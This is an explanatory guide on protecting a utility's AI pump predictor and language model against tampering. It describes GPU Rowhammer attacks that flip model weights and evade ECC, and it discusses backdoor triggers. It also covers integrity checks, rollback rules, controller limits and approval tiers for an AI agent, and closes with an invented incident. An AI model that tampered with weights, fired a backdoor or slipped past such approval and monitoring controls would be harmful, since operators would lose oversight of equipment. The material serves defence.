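| GeForge | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | Gives the attacker control of the computer | ECC or an IOMMU |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | Ruins accuracy, steals weights and keys, and gives the attacker control of the computer | ECC; an IOMMU alone is not enough |
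| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | Crashes the card or gives the attacker control of the computer, even with ECC on | No complete defence; ECC and an IOMMU together reduce the risk |

GPUBreach lowered model accuracy to 0% without changing any weights. It altered one instruction in a software library that the graphics card had loaded, so a hash of the weights would still have matched the original.

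GPUThor overcomes ECC by flipping more bits. On these cards, ECC apparently works on groups of 16 bytes. It can repair one flipped bit in a group and detect two. If three flip, it may correct the data wrongly and report no error. With ECC off, GPUThor flipped between 72,000 and 377,000 bits per gigabyte, up to 500 times as many as GDDRHammer. On an RTX A6000 with ECC on, it caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each one made the card unusable until someone reset it. Lin and colleagues also used such errors to gain control of the computer through a program run by an ordinary user.

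Several other cards, including the A10, L4, L40 and A30, showed no bit flips when tested. They may resist Rowhammer, or they may be vulnerable to a different attack pattern.

#### Is this a realistic threat to a utility?

The attacker has to run a program on the victim's graphics card, which is easiest on a cloud server that several customers share. On the utility's own server, the attacker would have to break in first, and if they had administrator rights, they could change the weights without Rowhammer.

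*Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) proposes checksums for the intermediate results that a language model stores and reuses. It also reports that the maintainers of vLLM, a program for running language models, declined the fix in April because they considered the attack implausible in current deployments. That is still a fair judgement for a server that runs one organisation's model, but it is harder to defend for shared servers now that GPUThor has defeated ECC.

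A small utility might still buy the RTX A6000, because its 48 GB of memory can hold the 35 GB quantized language model. The utility should turn on both ECC and the IOMMU and run nothing else on the card. OSG (2026), a network that shares computing power among researchers, summarises NVIDIA's advice, which also includes using data-centre cards where security matters most. OSG adds that a driver update alone does not solve the problem.

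NVIDIA also recommends watching for memory errors and unexpected resets. A sudden burst could mean an attack or a failing card, and the utility should take the card out of service in either case. An absence of reported errors is weaker evidence that the memory is intact, because Lin and colleagues found that the counter of corrected errors became unreliable after a few thousand, and ECC may not report a triple bit flip.

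### Checking a model while it runs

Error-correcting (ECC) memory corrects hardware faults but doesn't detect changes made by software, because it computes new check bits for whatever data is written. To detect an intruder's changes, the utility has to compare the running model with a trusted reference.

This is simple for the pump predictor, which produces scores once an hour. The server can start the program each time, verify the 20 MB file, calculate the 200 scores and close the program. A change in memory then lasts less than an hour, and the extra work takes a fraction of a second.

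The language model is too large to reload for every question. The utility could restart it every night. Between restarts, it has several other ways to check the model:

| Check | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| ECC memory | 6.5% of memory; 3% to 10% lower speed | Some multiple flips; all changes made by software |
| Re-hashing the files on disk | About two minutes for 35 GB | All changes in memory |
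| Hashing the weights in the graphics card's memory | The card has to read every weight | Altered program code; changes that someone reverses before the next check |
| Running a fixed test text | About 1% to 7.7% more computing time | Up to 6% of single-bit flips |

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) proposes a method that, like Sentry, hashes the weights on the graphics card. Graphics cards can read their own memory at about a terabyte per second, so reading 35 GB would take at least 35 milliseconds, plus the time to compute the hash. The software may rearrange the weights as it loads them, so the utility would have to record a separate reference hash immediately after a verified start. An intruder who controls the server could still fake the result, although Spoczynski and Melara expect future hardware to prove that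 nobody has tampered with the check.

*LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that uses a fixed test text. The server feeds the model about 200 tokens, or pieces of text, and compares its last layer's output with stored values. A changed weight usually alters this output, even if the model's answer stays the same. In the experiments, the method detected more than 94% of single-bit flips and nearly all multiple flips. It also detects some faults that a hash of the weights would miss, such as errors in the arithmetic. The program can then repair up to 50 damaged weights per layer, more than 100 times as fast as reloading the model.

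Tahmasivand and colleagues thought less frequent checks could also be safe because an attacker needed about 30 hours to flip a useful bit. GPUThor has made that assumption outdated. An attacker who knows the test text might also choose changes that don't affect the test result, so the utility should keep the text secret and replace it from time to time.

An exact comparison can also raise false alarms. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. In 210 runs without injected faults, *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* found that recalculating the same data could give slightly different bits. The software therefore needs a setting that fixes the order of the calculations.

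Checksums can also verify the model's arithmetic at each step. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) recommends this only for selected layers, because the checks add memory reads, and memory speed already limits most language models. The checks mainly detect calculation errors. If a weight is already wrong, both sides of the comparison use it and still match.

### Telling a bad sensor from a bad model

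CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to keep timestamped logs of an AI system's inputs and outputs. The utility can then rerun any past calculation on a clean archived copy of the predictor. If the clean copy gives a different score, the running model or its software had changed. If the score is the same, the cause of any error is in the readings or in the model the utility approved.

| Cause | Typical signs | Score from the clean copy | Next step |
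|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor failure | A reading freezes, jumps or contradicts other sensors | Same | Measure the pump with a handheld instrument |
| Drift | The predictor makes more errors over several months, often with one type of pump | Same | Compare past scores with what crews found during repairs |
| Tampering | Scores change suddenly, perhaps for only a few pumps | Different | Compare the running package with the archive |
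| Triggered backdoor | The score of a worn pump suddenly drops | Same | Change the logged readings slightly and see whether the alarm returns |

Falsified readings can look like a sensor failure or like a healthy pump, so the handheld instrument is useful for checking them too. The backdoor is the hardest to recognise, because the files are unchanged and the clean copy contains the same backdoor. Someone has to suspect the score first, for instance because the utility's own simple model gives a different result. But once an attacker has used the trigger, it is recorded in the log, so investigators have the example that the testers lacked before deployment.

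#### How many false alarms to expect

The agencies ask operators to compare the number of false alarms with real ones but do not set an acceptable rate. The utility can estimate its false alarm rate from the acceptance test, in which the predictor raised 14 false alarms in 2,000 weekly records. At that rate, 200 healthy pumps would cause about 1.4 false alarms a week, or 73 a year. Suppose 12 pumps a year are about to fail and the predictor detects ten of them. About one alarm in eight would then be real. This is acceptable if each alarm leads to an hour's inspection, but not if it means replacing a pump.

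The normal rate of false alarms can help to detect tampering. If the alarms are independent, the chance of having none for four weeks is about 0.4%, so four weeks without an alarm should arouse suspicion. But an attacker who silenced the alarm for only one pump would hardly change the total number of alarms.

For a predictive maintenance system, the agencies also suggest statistical process control, which flags values outside their usual range. Engineers often set the limits at three standard deviations from the average. If ordinary values follow a normal distribution, 0.27% of them fall outside these limits. The predictor produces 4,800 scores a day, so this rule would cause about 13 false alarms daily. Checking one average per pump per day instead would reduce them to about one every two days.

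### Updating the predictor

When the vendor releases predictor 3.3, the utility treats it as a new model and puts it through quarantine. The change then takes five steps:

1. **Copy.** Staff put the new package in a separate folder on the predictor's server and check its hashes there. Version 3.2 keeps running.
2. **Test.** They repeat the acceptance tests and add any pumps that have failed since the last version. They compare the results for each type of pump, because a better average can hide a worse result for submersible pumps.
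3. **Run both versions.** For four weeks, both receive live readings, but crews act only on the scores from 3.2. Engineers investigate large disagreements. With 12 failures a year, only about one pump will fail during this period, so the trial can reveal software faults but not which version predicts better.
4. **Switch.** Two people change the approved version in the registry. They do this on a quiet weekday morning, when the engineers who know the system are at work.
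5. **Keep a way back.** Version 3.2 stays on the server as an approved fallback for 30 days. If the new version behaves strangely, staff restore the complete old package, since the old weights may give plausible but wrong scores with the new preprocessing.

CISA and ASD's ACSC also recommend refining models with new operating data. Each retrained model is a new version and has to go through the same steps.

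#### When the old version is unsafe

A version that worked well last month may no longer be safe to restore. Suppose version 3.3 fixes a flaw that lets an attacker take over the server with a specially prepared sensor message. If staff go back to 3.2 because 3.3 raises too many false alarms, they bring back the flaw. An attacker might cause the false alarms to get staff to restore 3.2.

The registry should therefore record why the utility withdrew each version, and the server should refuse any version below a minimum number. Staff raise that number whenever they learn of a serious flaw. The server's security chip can store the number in a counter that can only go up, so an intruder cannot lower it. If no safe version remains, the utility switches the predictor off and crews return to a fixed inspection schedule.

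#### Prompt patches and rare maintenance windows

Security teams want to install a fix within days, but an OT operator may be able to stop a process only twice a year. The GPUThor attack shows how these schedules can conflict. According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, NVIDIA issued its security notice on 21 August 2026, and the researchers planned to publish their attack code on 15 November, 86 days later. Turning on ECC requires a restart, and an operator with a maintenance window every six months had slightly less than an even chance of having one between those dates.

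The best solution is to avoid the conflict when designing the system. The utility's predictor runs on a server that controls nothing, so staff can restart it at any time without stopping the pumps. If a Level 1 model shares a controller with essential functions, staff have to wait for the next window to restart it. Until then, the operator can block the route to the flaw, remove other programs from the device or switch off the AI feature.

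Waiting is sometimes safer even when a restart is possible, because a hurried update can stop a process just as an attack can. The operator should shorten the tests only if attackers can reach the flaw and are already exploiting it or probably soon will be.

### Safeguards that work even if the model is compromised

If an intruder gains complete control of a model, the damage depends on what the surrounding equipment allows it to do. The utility's control network sends readings to the predictor's server, which has no connection back, so a compromised predictor can mislead the maintenance crews but cannot send a command to a pump.

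Some models need to influence equipment. Suppose the utility later uses one to choose pump speeds that save electricity. The model sends its requests to a conventional controller, which enforces fixed limits:

| Rule in the controller | What the model does | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Speed stays between 600 and 1,400 revolutions per minute (rpm) | Requests 3,000 rpm | The pump runs at 1,400 rpm |
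| Speed changes by no more than 50 rpm per minute | Requests 1,200 rpm when the pump is at 800 | The change takes eight minutes |
| The pump starts at most four times an hour | Requests a fifth start | The controller refuses and alerts the operator |
| High pressure stops the pump | Requests that it keep running | The pump stops |
| A valid request arrives at least once a minute | Sends nothing | The controller returns to its ordinary program |

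These rules have to be in a device that the model's server cannot reprogram. They also have to cover combinations of permitted actions. Running a pump at 1,400 rpm is within the speed limit, but doing so all night could empty a reservoir, so the controller also needs a minimum water level.

CISA and ASD's ACSC want people to approve important actions, because a problem in an AI system that directly controls equipment can escalate before operators notice. Approval is of little use if the screen shows only a recommendation and a button. The operator should also see the readings, the recent trend and the result of the check against the fixed vibration limit, and should have enough time to disagree. Even then, people who have approved many correct recommendations tend to check the next one less carefully.

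The agencies also warn that staff may lose the skills they need when the AI fails. They suggest training staff to check its output with other instruments or their own senses. An experienced mechanic, for example, can often hear or feel a worn bearing. The utility could switch the predictor off for a week every few months so that crews practise planning inspections without it.

The utility should decide in advance when to stop using the model, so that staff don't have to debate it during an incident. It might switch the model off after any unexplained hash mismatch, two missed failures in three months or a day without valid scores. The plan should also state who takes over and which inspections they do first.

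### How much should AI decide?

The agencies say language models "almost certainly" should not make OT safety decisions because the models are unreliable. There is still a reasonable case for more automation in general. A pressure surge can burst a pipe before anyone has read the alarm, and an unstaffed pumping station has nobody on site to approve anything. In Richmond, the basement flooded because valves could not close automatically without power. Human operators also get tired and make mistakes. AI models are improving quickly, so a rule based on their errors in 2025 could become too strict.

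Most of these arguments support fast, simple automation, which doesn't require a language model. A pressure switch acts in a fraction of a second, and engineers can test all its states. A small predictive model can also be suitable if a conventional controller limits its output.

It is hard to prove that a language model is safe enough. A system that makes one decision a minute makes 525,600 a year, so even if it were right 99.99% of the time, about 53 would be wrong. A better model would make fewer errors, but showing that the error rate is below one in a million would take about three million independent tests without a failure. Even those tests would not cover instructions that an attacker had hidden in the model's input. A language model is more useful for finding a procedure or explaining an alarm, while conventional equipment makes the safety decision.

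#### Limits on AI agents

An AI agent can take several actions in a row without waiting for a person, so one misunderstanding can spread through many tasks. The utility can set its agent's limits according to how easily staff could reverse each action:

- **Without approval:** search repair records, draft a work order or suggest an inspection date.
- **With an employee's approval:** send a work order, buy parts or change the maintenance schedule.
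- **Never:** change a pump's settings, an alarm threshold, the model registry, the access rules or the monitoring.

The employee has to approve the exact action. If the agent prepares an order for two bearings, separate software should place that order and reject any later change. The software should also limit the number of actions, because even permitted ones can cause harm in large numbers. If an agent drafted 500 work orders overnight, staff could miss the one for a failing pump.

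Any operator should be able to suspend the agent's account immediately. Staff also need a list of the agent's unfinished tasks, or a half-completed change could leave a pump out of service with nobody assigned to repair it.

### An incident at the utility

In this invented incident, a separate computer compares the predictor's files with the registry at 2:00 on a Tuesday morning, as it does every six hours, and finds that the hash of the weight file is wrong. The predictor's own server should have detected this at its last hourly start but has reported nothing, so someone may have disabled its check.

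The monitoring service that the utility shares with its neighbours calls the operator on duty. Following the written plan, the operator blocks the predictor's scores from the maintenance screens and disconnects its server from the network. The operator leaves the server on because its memory may contain evidence. The pumps keep running as before, and at 7:00 the crews start their fixed inspections.

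By 9:00, engineers have compared the altered file with the archived copy. Forty of the five million weights differ, all in the model's last layer. A damaged disk would be unlikely to produce this pattern, and nobody has approved a change, so the engineers treat it as an attack.

They then run the logged readings from the past 90 days through the archived predictor, which takes about 432,000 calculations. Its scores match the deployed model's until 21:00 on Monday. After that, the altered model gave low scores to four pumps at one station, including one that should have raised an alarm. The intruder might have falsified the readings as well, so a crew visits all four pumps with handheld instruments. The crew finds a worn bearing in the pump with the missing alarm and starts the standby pump.

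Meanwhile, the utility informs the national cybersecurity agency, the vendor and neighbouring utilities that use the same predictor. The utility's lawyer checks the legal deadlines for reporting. Staff find from the access logs that the intruder used a support account they had opened for the vendor on Friday and forgotten to close. They close it, replace the passwords and certificates on the server, and look for signs of the intruder on the historian, the language model's server and the computer that holds the registry.

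The intruder could also have copied the decrypted weights. The utility therefore encrypts its copy with a new key, asks the vendor for a retrained version and watches more closely for outputs that differ from those of its own simple model.

On Wednesday, after copying the server's memory and disk for the investigators, staff erase the server and reinstall its software from trusted copies. Restoring only the weights would have left any hidden malware in place. Staff then install version 3.2 from the archive, check its signature and hashes, and repeat the test on the 60 failed pumps. The results match those in the registry.

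Two people approve the restart, and the predictor returns to service on Friday morning. Crews continue their fixed inspections for another two weeks while engineers compare the findings with the predictor's scores. The utility sets every vendor account to close automatically after two hours and has the separate computer check the files every hour instead of every six.
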